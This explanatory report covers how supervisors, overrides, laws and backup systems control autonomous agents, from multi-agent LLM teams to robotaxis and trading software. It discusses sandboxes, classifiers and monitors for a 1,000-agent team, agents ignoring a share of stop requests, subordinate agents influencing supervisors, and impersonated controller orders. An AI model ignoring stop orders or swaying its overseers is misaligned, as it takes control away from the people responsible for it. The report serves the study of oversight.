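The supervised team answered the same number of questions correctly and used 30 per cent fewer tokens, even counting the supervisor's tokens, which made up about 15 per cent of the total. It answered two more questions correctly at level 3 and two fewer at level 2, so these differences are smaller than they look. Supervision added up to a minute and a half per task on average.

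On five other benchmarks, run with a smaller model, token use fell by 6 to 24 per cent. Accuracy rose on three and fell by a little over one point on the other two. The largest gain, from 30 to 36.7 per cent on a mathematics competition, came from solving two more of the 30 problems. Lin and colleagues think accuracy fell on two benchmarks because the supervisor sometimes shortened text too much. They found that apparent clutter, such as a page's formatting code or a sign that text had been cut off, can help an agent decide what to do next.

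They also switched off parts of the supervisor one at a time. When it no longer shortened long observations, the saving on GAIA fell to 16 per cent. Accuracy dropped to 47.9 per cent without error correction and to 48.5 per cent without guidance. Those drops are only five and four questions out of 165, so the evidence that SupervisorAgent lowers costs is much stronger than the evidence that it improves answers.

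Even the token savings depend on how wasteful the team was to begin with. Lin and colleagues tried SupervisorAgent with another framework, AWorld, on 30 token-heavy tasks. With SupervisorAgent, AWorld used 37 per cent fewer tokens than with its own checking agent and solved 11 tasks instead of 9. AWorld with no checker solved 7 tasks, and adding SupervisorAgent to that version raised token use by about 45 per cent.

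The filter also limits what the supervisor can catch. A short, fluent report that wrongly states a debt of $4 million would not trigger the filter, which calls the supervisor only for crashes, loops and overlong texts.

### Where central supervision helps and hurts

Kim and colleagues compared five designs: one agent working alone, independent agents whose results a program simply joined, peers that debated, workers under a central lead, and a hybrid with a lead and some contact between workers. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations. Each design had the same prompts, tools and overall computing budget. The table gives the success rate of one agent and the relative change for two of the team designs.

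| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Central lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Financial analysis suits a central lead because agents can study news, filings and operations separately, whereas each step in the crafting tasks depends on the one before. A single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centrally led team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between agents used up budget they needed for the task.

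Teams of peers did better than teams with a central lead on web research (+9 per cent) and office tasks (+6 per cent), and their performance dropped a little less on crafting (−42 per cent). Across all tasks and team designs, teams did about as well on average as a single agent.

The drop in crafting, from 57 to 28 per cent, is too large to dismiss. The drop in command-line work is less certain, because Kim and colleagues tested each combination on only 20 of those tasks. The fixed budget also put supervision at a disadvantage, because a central team took 28 turns on average, compared with 7 for a single agent. An owner willing to pay for the extra turns might see a smaller drop.

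Kim and colleagues found that adding agents generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on about 45 per cent of tasks. Of their results, this one held up best in statistical checks. Office tasks were an exception, since teams of peers still improved on a single agent that already succeeded on 63 per cent. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models will pass 45 per cent alone on many of the same tasks, so a lead agent that helped in 2025 may now be a needless expense on those tasks, while a team may be worth trying on harder ones.

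### How errors spread

In the best-known figures from this work, Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, peers 7.8 times and centrally led teams 4.4 times, compared with one agent. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not show that a lead prevents three quarters of wrong answers. The designs differed far less in the share of tasks they failed, which was 63 per cent for independent teams, 54 per cent for centrally led teams and 53 per cent for single agents. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the amplification figure by itself did not help to predict success.

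Leads seem to catch some types of error better than others. Independent teams left out information they had already established in 24.1 per cent of cases, compared with 8.3 per cent for central teams. With a lead, contradictions fell from 16.8 to 9.1 per cent and numerical errors from 23.2 to 18.3 per cent. The smaller drop in numerical errors makes sense, because a lead can spot a contradiction by comparing two reports but may have to redo a calculation to find a wrong number. The comparison somewhat overstates the lead's effect, since the independent agents did not vote on their answers.

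In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Stoica and colleagues (2025) sorted failures in more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks into 14 types, which fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and weak checking of results. A lead agent can address weak checking by reading results more carefully, but it can't easily fix a badly designed division of labour, especially one it devised itself.

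### Evidence from newer models

Results from 2026 confirm that the best design depends on the task. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 very hard research problems in mathematics. Independent agents solved 35 per cent and a team of four solved 57 per cent. Agents solved 78 per cent when they first explored different approaches and a team then checked each promising answer. Agents that collaborate from the start tend to settle on one idea too early, so the timing of supervision matters as well as its amount. In another test, the same ten agents did better as one group on some tasks and as separate teams on others, with differences of up to 13 points.

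Agents can also do well without a lead when the work divides naturally. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's study, describes 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and shared their findings on a forum. A separate agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and new. The group found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while agents working in isolation found 21 using 6.5 million. Much of this difference arose because the group searched more widely. Within the same directories, the two approaches used about as many tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so a lead who chose either approach alone would have missed flaws that the other found.

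The case for a single decision-maker is stronger when agents serve different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated users who shared a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Naming a team leader and clearly stating priorities improved results for the shared budget, but the fixes that worked varied by environment.

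Team size also matters. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose again in larger teams. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and estimated that a team of ten would need about 157 turns. They concluded that on a fixed budget, agents have too little capacity left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four.

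### One lead and 999 helpers

In November 2026, Anthropic reported on a team far larger than that limit. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026), 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The agents received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 proved lemmas from an earlier version.

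The team had one lead and 999 helpers. Under their instructions, the lead was to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were to expect work from the lead and ask it about anything unclear. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work, so none of them had to read 999 streams of messages. Each wrote on its own branch of the code and submitted proofs to a common version, where an automatic grader checked them.

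The safety controls were outside this hierarchy. Each agent ran in a *sandbox*, a sealed computing environment with no internet access. A gateway outside the sandboxes handled every request to the model, the database and the code store. A classifier checked each command and file edit before it ran, as a shield would, but without a shield's proof of safety. A second monitor reviewed the team's actions separately from the live run.

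This result doesn't refute the earlier findings about small teams, because a long proof breaks into many parts that agents can check separately, and the database replaced most of the messages that slow other teams down. Martin and colleagues call it a toy experiment. It shows that a team this large can work with very little central direction, but it doesn't show how much the lead contributed, because there was no comparison team without one.

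### Enforced and instructed overrides

The lead in that experiment directed its helpers only through instructions. The tools that Martin and colleagues list for each agent include no way to stop another agent. The sandbox, however, enforced the restriction on internet access, so a helper without access could not go online regardless of what it decided.

An override is *enforced* if it takes effect whatever the agent does next, as when software withdraws a permission, refuses a tool call, rejects a submission or ends the agent's process. It is only *instructed* if it arrives as text that the agent has to act on. A language model can decide on either kind. When the lead in the merger example decides to stop a worker, it can write "stop work on the filings", in which case the worker may carry on, or it can call a tool that ends the worker's process.

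The difference grows with the size of the team. If agents ignore 2 per cent of requests to stop, a rate within the range Biyani and colleagues measured, a message to three agents would usually stop all of them, but a message to 999 would leave about 20 running.

Enforcement can also improve ordinary coordination. In a study by Paliskara and colleagues, agents placing food orders sometimes did so without reading messages from the rest of the group. Software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages fixed more of the failed orders than running them again did. That comparison doesn't show whether a firmly worded instruction would have worked as well. The software could ensure only that agents opened the messages, not that they took them into account.

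Enforced overrides are cruder than instructions, because ending a process may leave a file half edited and lose any findings the worker had not yet reported. An instruction can explain what was wrong and let the worker save its work and hand it over. A designer can combine the two by having the supervisor send a message first, then end the process if the worker is still active after a deadline. An instruction is not enough for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database, because the system has to block them before they happen.

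### Supervisors with the workers' blind spots

A supervising agent can correct only the mistakes it recognises. According to Lattimer and colleagues, agents running on the same or similar models often make the same mistakes, so their judgements are less independent than those of a human team.

Suppose workers produce 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. A supervisor corrects 8 of the wrong answers but replaces 5 right ones with wrong ones, which reduces the errors from 10 to 7. If the supervisor shares most of the workers' misconceptions, it may correct only 2 while still introducing 5 errors, which raises the total to 13. Workers may also accept a mistaken correction, because models tend to agree with what they are told even when it is wrong. Subordinate agents can also influence the agent that supervises them.

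There is only weak evidence that using a different model as the lead would help. When Kim and colleagues tested mixed teams on web research, centrally led teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while teams of peers gained 2 points. Strong workers under a weak lead did better than weak workers under a strong one. These tests covered only 13 combinations on one benchmark, and they measured overall success, so they don't show whether a different model catches more of the workers' errors.

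A separate check on whether the work is finished can help. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) quotes a description of a system in which an independent checker stops the lead from moving on when the main agent wrongly believes it has completed a task. Checking what agents did along the way is harder. Gao and colleagues note that agents may run for hours or days and leave long, messy records in ordinary language, which people struggle to interpret in large numbers.

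The most dependable checks don't rely on a language model's judgement. In the Fermat experiment, Lean would reject an invalid step even if all 1,000 agents found it convincing. Programmers can get some of the same protection by running tests, although tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. For the merger report, a program could compare the debt figure with the original filing, but it could not check the forecast of the merger's outcome.

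## What powers do laws give to redirect or stop autonomous systems?

Most of the controllers described so far belong to whoever runs the agents, but a law can give some of that control to an outsider, such as a fire officer who needs a company's driverless taxis to stay out of a street. California's Assembly Bill 1777, which became law in 2024, sets out what emergency officials may demand of driverless fleets. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits these fleets need, adopted fuller regulations on 28 April 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*, the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

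| Power | Who holds it | What it covers | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofencing message | Emergency officials | A company's whole fleet, in one area | The company must act within two minutes |
| Phone line or voice device | Emergency officials | One vehicle | A person must answer within 30 seconds |
| Override system inside the vehicle | Police and firefighters | One vehicle, if it has such a system | On the spot |
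| Permit restriction | DMV | A company's fleet size, area, roads or hours | At once if there is an imminent hazard |

The duties fall on the *manufacturer*, which in California law includes a company that fits autonomous technology to somebody else's cars.

### From the official to the car

Suppose a warehouse is on fire and a dispatcher wants driverless taxis to keep away from the surrounding blocks. The dispatcher can send an *emergency geofencing message*, an order that marks off an area. Under the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751*, the process works like this:

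1. Well before the fire, the dispatcher's agency tells the manufacturer that it wants to be able to send such messages. The manufacturer has 30 business days, about six weeks, to supply the information the agency needs.
2. The dispatcher sends the message by any commonly available method. It identifies the place, for example by address, junction or coordinates, and directs vehicles to leave or avoid it. It also gives an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency.
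3. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the manufacturer directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
4. The cars act on that direction by driving out of the area or planning routes around it.
5. The restriction ends when the time runs out, unless an official extends it.

The statute lets officials, including dispatchers, police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews, send a message without a senior officer's approval. The emergency must be sudden and unexpected and require immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services, so a planned parade would not qualify.

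The two-minute limit applies to the manufacturer's direction, not to the cars' movements. A car 1 kilometre from the fire and driving towards it at 40 km/h arrives in a minute and a half, so it could enter the area before the manufacturer had to send the direction. The statute sets no deadline for cars already inside to leave. It also does not require the manufacturer to tell the dispatcher that it has sent the direction or that the last car has left.

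The DMV's public description is stricter than the regulation. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), any vehicle inside the area must exit, no others may enter, and violations may lead the department to restrict or suspend a permit. The regulation, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, repeats the statute's narrower duty to issue a direction. If a car ignored the direction, the manufacturer could argue that it had complied. The department could still act against the permit if it found that the cars posed an unreasonable risk.

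The dispatcher's message is an instructed override, in the sense used for language-model agents, because it takes effect only if the manufacturer acts on it. The manufacturer may be able to enforce its own direction to the cars, for instance by removing the streets from their route-planning map.

An order to leave can also be wrong for a particular car. If fire hoses lie across the only exit, driving out could damage them and cut off the firefighters' water. An official can then reach a remote human operator by phoning the manufacturer or speaking through a device in the car. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs. The statute joins these abilities with "or", so it is unclear whether a company has to offer all three.

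The statute requires the operator who answers the phone to have situational awareness of all the autonomous vehicles on public roads, which is hard for one person if the fleet is large. The regulation requires awareness only of "the autonomous vehicle".

The statute's geofencing and phone-line duties apply to driverless lorries, but commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more need not have the voice device or give officials access to an override system.

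### Remote drivers and remote assistants

An official who calls about a driverless car may reach either a *remote driver* or a *remote assistant*. If a parked van blocked the car's lane, a remote driver would steer the car around it in real time. A remote assistant might tell the car that the van is not going to move and that the other lane may be used, but the car would decide when to pull out. In the terms used earlier, a remote driver interrupts the car's own policy, while an assistant mostly supplies information or changes the car's goal.

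| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Braking, steering, accelerating or changing gear | Giving information, advice, or new goals and tasks |
| State permit | Required | Not required |
| Driving record | Three years with a valid licence, at most one violation point and no at-fault crash causing injury or death; ten years without a drink- or drug-driving conviction | A valid licence |
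| Training | Company certification for each type of driving task | Company certification for each type of request |

The California DMV applies the same requirements to commercial fleets as to test fleets.

The division is less clear than these definitions suggest. The California DMV also requires that every assistant be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its current path and hold it there. An assistant who does this on a fast road could cause a crash without steering. The lighter requirements for assistants make sense if stopping is usually the safe choice, but a stopped agent can endanger others, as the blocked corridor showed.

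To get a driverless permit, a manufacturer must submit a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk. It must give the average and maximum delay between the car and the remote assistant, and explain how the manufacturer tested that its operations can cope with such delays.

### Objections from industry

The California DMV published a first draft for comment in April 2025 and revised it twice. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* records the objections and the department's replies, and the department conceded several points that affect overrides.

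The most important change removed draft wording, shown in a marked-up text from the California DMV (2025), that prohibited autonomous vehicles from operating in a geofenced area until the agency that sent the message allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute. The department agreed and instead required the manufacturer to issue a direction for a stated time.

If an official forgot about the message under the draft, cars would have stayed out of the area indefinitely, even if the fire had been out for hours. The final rule lets them return when the time runs out, whether or not the fire is still burning. This restricts the fleet less, but it relies on a busy official to extend the order in time.

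Other companies build vehicles for driverless use from the start, and commenters doubted that officials could always move such vehicles. The department added a condition, so remote staff are required to let officials move a vehicle only if it has an override system. If a vehicle without one blocks a street, police will have to rely on the remote operator or a tow truck.

The department had also planned to require a state permit for every remote assistant. Companies replied that assistants only give guidance while the car keeps control of the driving. The department agreed and added that permits would be a burden because assistants may change jobs often. The companies' argument is convincing when an assistant gives advice about a parked van, but less convincing when the assistant has the power to stop a car in traffic.

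A fourth change, to California's reporting rules, affects how much anyone can learn about overrides. The state used to require companies to report every *disengagement*, meaning any time someone or something switched off autonomous mode. Companies opposed expanding these reports because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. The department now asks for reports of system failures relevant to driving, vehicle immobilisations and hard braking. It argues that the old figures gave no meaningful insight into safety. That may be true of the totals, since a cautious company could look worse than a careless one. However, the new failure reports leave out cases where a test driver takes over before anything has failed, and these overrides are often the ones that prevent harm.

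The department gave way on some points, but according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, it rejected complaints that the safety case was too broad. It also kept its right to have outside experts review safety cases, and promised to bind them to confidentiality to address worries about trade secrets.

### How California has used its powers

There appear to be no published figures on how many geofencing messages officials have sent since July 2026 or how quickly fleets complied, so it is too early to say whether two minutes is fast enough.

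The DMV, however, has used its own power over permits. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, from continuing to operate them on California's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents behind the decision. In one, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101. In the other, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers during a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them.

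The second incident involved a traffic break, an older kind of official command that works only if drivers recognise what the patrol car is doing. The Waymo car apparently did not. A geofencing message avoids this problem because it goes to the company, but it is too slow for an officer who needs the cars behind to slow down immediately.

The regulations define an *imminent hazard* as an operating condition that is substantially likely to lead to severe injury if the department waits for a full investigation. Waymo emphasised that the construction-zone incident had caused no collisions or injuries. This is relevant to the incident's severity but doesn't settle whether the hazard was imminent, because the test concerns the likelihood of future injury. The DMV pointed to repeated incursions into construction zones despite corrective action and earlier restrictions.

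A ban on one type of road forbids some actions but leaves Waymo's cars free to choose their routes and movements on other streets. The company may also continue testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The regulations allow other partial measures, such as a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a ban on driving in certain weather. The department can therefore remove the dangerous behaviour without stopping every car, much as a maximally permissive controller would, but it has no model for calculating the smallest sufficient restriction.

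Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo responded to the order by stopping freeway rides in all its markets, although the DMV has authority only in California. It was the second time in 2026 that the company had halted freeway rides in the state over safety.

To return, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the restriction will last until the company corrects the problems. Under the regulations for test permits, the manufacturer submits data on how it has fixed the deficiencies, and the department that imposed the restriction must lift it once it is satisfied. Inside Global Tech notes that the regulations give the department wide discretion and do not define "unreasonable risk".

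Geofencing messages get even less review. Under the statute, the manufacturer cannot contest a message before acting on it, and the official does not have to explain the decision afterwards. Omitting an appeal is reasonable in an emergency such as a building fire, but a later check on whether the area and duration made sense would take little effort and would provide the missing evidence about how well the power works.

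### Paying for a blocked road

The two-minute rule and a freeway ban do not remove a car that has already stopped in front of a fire engine. Writing for an association of California cities, Conklin (2026) complained in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that the law did not require companies to send anyone to the scene, so emergency crews might have to deal with the car themselves. San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA) reports in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes during a power cut in December 2025. City officials and Waymo agreed that companies relied too much on first responders to remove disabled vehicles.

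Another law, Senate Bill 1246, will let local authorities impose penalties of up to $10,000 from 2028 when driverless vehicles obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). A version of the bill summarised by CalMatters required companies to dispatch local technicians immediately after a crash or an official's request. It also required remote drivers to be based in the United States and companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest possible number of simultaneous remote sessions.

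The geofencing rule depends on whether the company sent a direction, but the fine depends on whether the road is actually clear, so the company has a reason to make sure that its cars obey. However, the fine applies only after 30 minutes, so a car could block an ambulance for 25 minutes without triggering it.

### Texas and the federal regulator

Texas has responded to similar incidents with new regulations that will require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of autonomous fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Firefighters can learn from a plan how to deal with a car before they encounter one, and the state can withdraw a licence. But neither by itself lets an official redirect a fleet during a fire, which a geofencing message does in California.

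In July 2026 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), warned robotaxi companies to prevent their vehicles from blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). The warning reaches fleets in every state, but it works over weeks and leaves the companies to decide how to comply, so it is closer to announcing an intervention rule than to overriding a car.

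Federal law may also limit what states can do. Inside Global Tech points out that California's design requirements, including the two-way voice device, may intrude on matters that NHTSA regulates, so federal law could displace them. The geofencing duty seems less vulnerable because it concerns how a company runs its fleet rather than how it builds a car. The California Teamsters union has vowed to sue over the regulations, and some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

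### The EU's stop button

California's rules cover one kind of machine and let officials outside the company intervene. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) covers many kinds of *high-risk* AI system, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. It gives the power to intervene to the people who oversee a system while it is in use, and it requires the supplier to design the system so that they can oversee it effectively.

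Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions and resist trusting the machine too readily. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context but sets no specific time limit for intervening, so the supplier must judge how quickly a person needs to be able to act. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system chooses the overseers and must give them the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

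Article 14 requires human oversight. A program that supervises other programs, such as a shield or a lead agent, could help an organisation comply but could not replace the human overseer. The article sets no limit on how many agents one person may oversee, although a supervisor has less attention for each agent as the number grows.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to driverless cars, because the Act leaves them to separate EU vehicle legislation, which must take the Act's requirements into account. The AI Act therefore gives European fire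 officers no equivalent of California's geofencing message.

### Britain's proposed compact

In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

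The compact aims to cover more than California's rules or Article 14, but so far it gives nobody the power to stop an autonomous system. To do that, it would have to specify who may intervene, in which systems and how quickly, and who would review the decision. Independent checks could provide some of the review that California's geofencing law lacks, if the checkers examine how people use their powers as well as how the systems behave.

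Governments may agree more easily on principles than on those details. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Any new power under such a bill would therefore probably have to wait for the negotiations.

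## What happens when the controller itself fails or is misused?

Suppose a fire officer uses a taxi company's control system to order its driverless cars out of Oak Street. The controller may be *absent*, so no order reaches the cars. It may be *wrong* and send them into Elm Street, where the fire engines are. Somebody may have *impersonated* it and ordered the cars to block Elm Street. Or a genuine official may use it for *improper ends*, such as keeping taxis away from a lawful protest. These failures need different remedies because a car can detect a failed link but can't detect a bad motive behind a properly signed order.

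### When no orders arrive

A controller that works 99.9 per cent of the time is unavailable for about 8.8 hours a year. If 1,000 robots each had a separate, equally reliable controller, and the failures were independent, about one robot would be without a controller at any moment and the others could work around it. If they share one controller, the total time robots spend without a controller is the same, but all 1,000 are without one at once.

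The designer has to decide in advance what the robots will do then.

| Without a controller, the agent | Safe for example when | Dangerous for example when |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | A robot is in an empty aisle | A car is in a fast lane |
| Continues on its own judgement | The road is clear and the sensors are good | The road has flooded and the car does not recognise this |
| Keeps the last order | The gap lasts a second or two | The order was to switch off the heating, and the night is freezing |
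| Follows a local safe routine | A car can pull over at a free kerb | A hundred cars pull over in the same narrow street |

An agent that loses its controller usually stops, but stopping can be dangerous. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one drone boat stalled during a US Navy test and another smashed into it. Continuing can be just as bad. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes robotaxis that drove onto flooded roads, including one that ended up in water almost to its headlights. Those cars had not lost their controller, but they show what can happen when a car has to make its own decisions in conditions it handles badly.

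A designer can combine the four responses. A warehouse robot might keep following its last order for two seconds, then navigate on its own for a minute, and then park in a reserved space. The last step works only if the warehouse can spare the floor space.

What counts as a safe state for a car is disputed. Engineers call the state that an automated car should reach when it cannot complete its trip a *minimal risk condition*. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that the engineering standard should set a minimum for this condition because some automated cars stop in junctions and traffic lanes.

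### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state's utilities regulator, the first lights failed at about noon, and the cars handled the outage for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

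A small excess of requests can create a long queue. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 44 arrive. After 55 minutes, 220 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five and a half minutes. The controller is still working, but it responds too late to help a car in the middle of a junction.

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including some caused by ordinary traffic. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers retrieved it. SFCTA's statement that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled appears to confuse stops with cars. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

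Emergency services could not easily correct the stuck cars. The surge in requests also delayed answers on the hotline for first responders, and city staff once waited almost an hour. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called this an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

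Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. This removes a check that Waymo had introduced out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Removing it is reasonable if the cars judge dark junctions well on their own, and 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they do. But Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car, so outsiders cannot work out how large a surge it could now handle.

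A backup controller is less useful if the same event can disable both controllers. If their failures were independent, two controllers that each work 99.9 per cent of the time would both be down for only about 32 seconds a year. But a disaster can easily make them fail together. In San Francisco, the same power cut hit the traffic lights and some of Waymo's own facilities, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it also knocked out mobile networks.

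### Other fleets that stopped

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 were affected and that the police blamed a "system failure". According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the cars stopped where they were, some on the city's ring roads, because they had lost contact with the company's cloud platform. The commentary also describes other drivers running into the back of stopped cars and one passenger being stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The police reported no injuries.

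This explanation fits what people observed, but Baidu has not confirmed it. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that the company had still not published the cause or described its repairs, although the service had resumed in some suburbs.

The Chinese authorities restricted the whole industry after one company's failure. They stopped issuing new permits in April, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), and lifted the suspension in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). A draft national standard would require a car to use its own systems to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote help. This addresses the right problem if Wuhan's cars stopped for the reason the commentary gives, though the car will still need somewhere safe to go.

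Boats have had similar trouble. In August 2025, an outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifting off California for almost an hour (Marine Link, 2026). A network can also fail because the fleet is too large for it. Wilkins, in *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*, quotes a finding that Starlink had shown limitations "under multiple-vehicle load", so a test with one boat may reveal little about how the network performs with two dozen.

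A fleet can also stop while its controller is working. After fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power and had to wait for tow trucks. A controller could not have moved the cars through the traffic, though it might have kept them out of it by sending a message earlier.

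Waymo now seems to step in sooner. On 18 November 2026, it reduced its fleet before a storm and then suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., but at least two cars still got into trouble on flooded streets (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Five days later, it stopped service before the next storm arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Stopping early avoids stranded cars, but passengers lose the service even if the storm turns out to be mild.

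### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage firm Knight Capital could not stop one of its trading programs in time. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the incident. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. It ran on eight servers, and when Knight updated the program, a technician missed one server, which still had an old function unused since 2003. The update reused the signal that had once switched this function on, so when customers' orders arrived with the signal, the eighth server started the old function. The function should have stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the counter that the function relied on and never retested it.

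The server therefore kept trading. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight could have stopped the faulty system sooner. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed large positions building up when trading began, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not block an order. Knight also had no guidance for its technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

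The operators tried to repair the program while it was running by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began to run the old function as well. A central controller's mistaken correction can do more damage than one agent's fault because it reaches every agent.

The SEC found that Knight had broken its *market access rule*, adopted in 2010. As the order describes it, the rule requires brokers with access to the markets to have:

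- controls that block orders which would exceed preset credit or capital limits
- controls that block erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders of an unreasonable price or size
- supervisory procedures and a written description of the controls
- a review at least once a year, and an annual certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply.

The first two are similar to a shield, since they check each order before it reaches the market. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the program within a second. A limit that low might also have blocked legitimate trades, because the account held other positions, but even a $1 billion limit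 would have ended the trading in about seven minutes.

### False orders and improper ones

Impersonating a central controller is attractive because one convincing message can redirect the whole fleet. Obedient agents may be especially easy to fool, as Biyani and colleagues found with language models.

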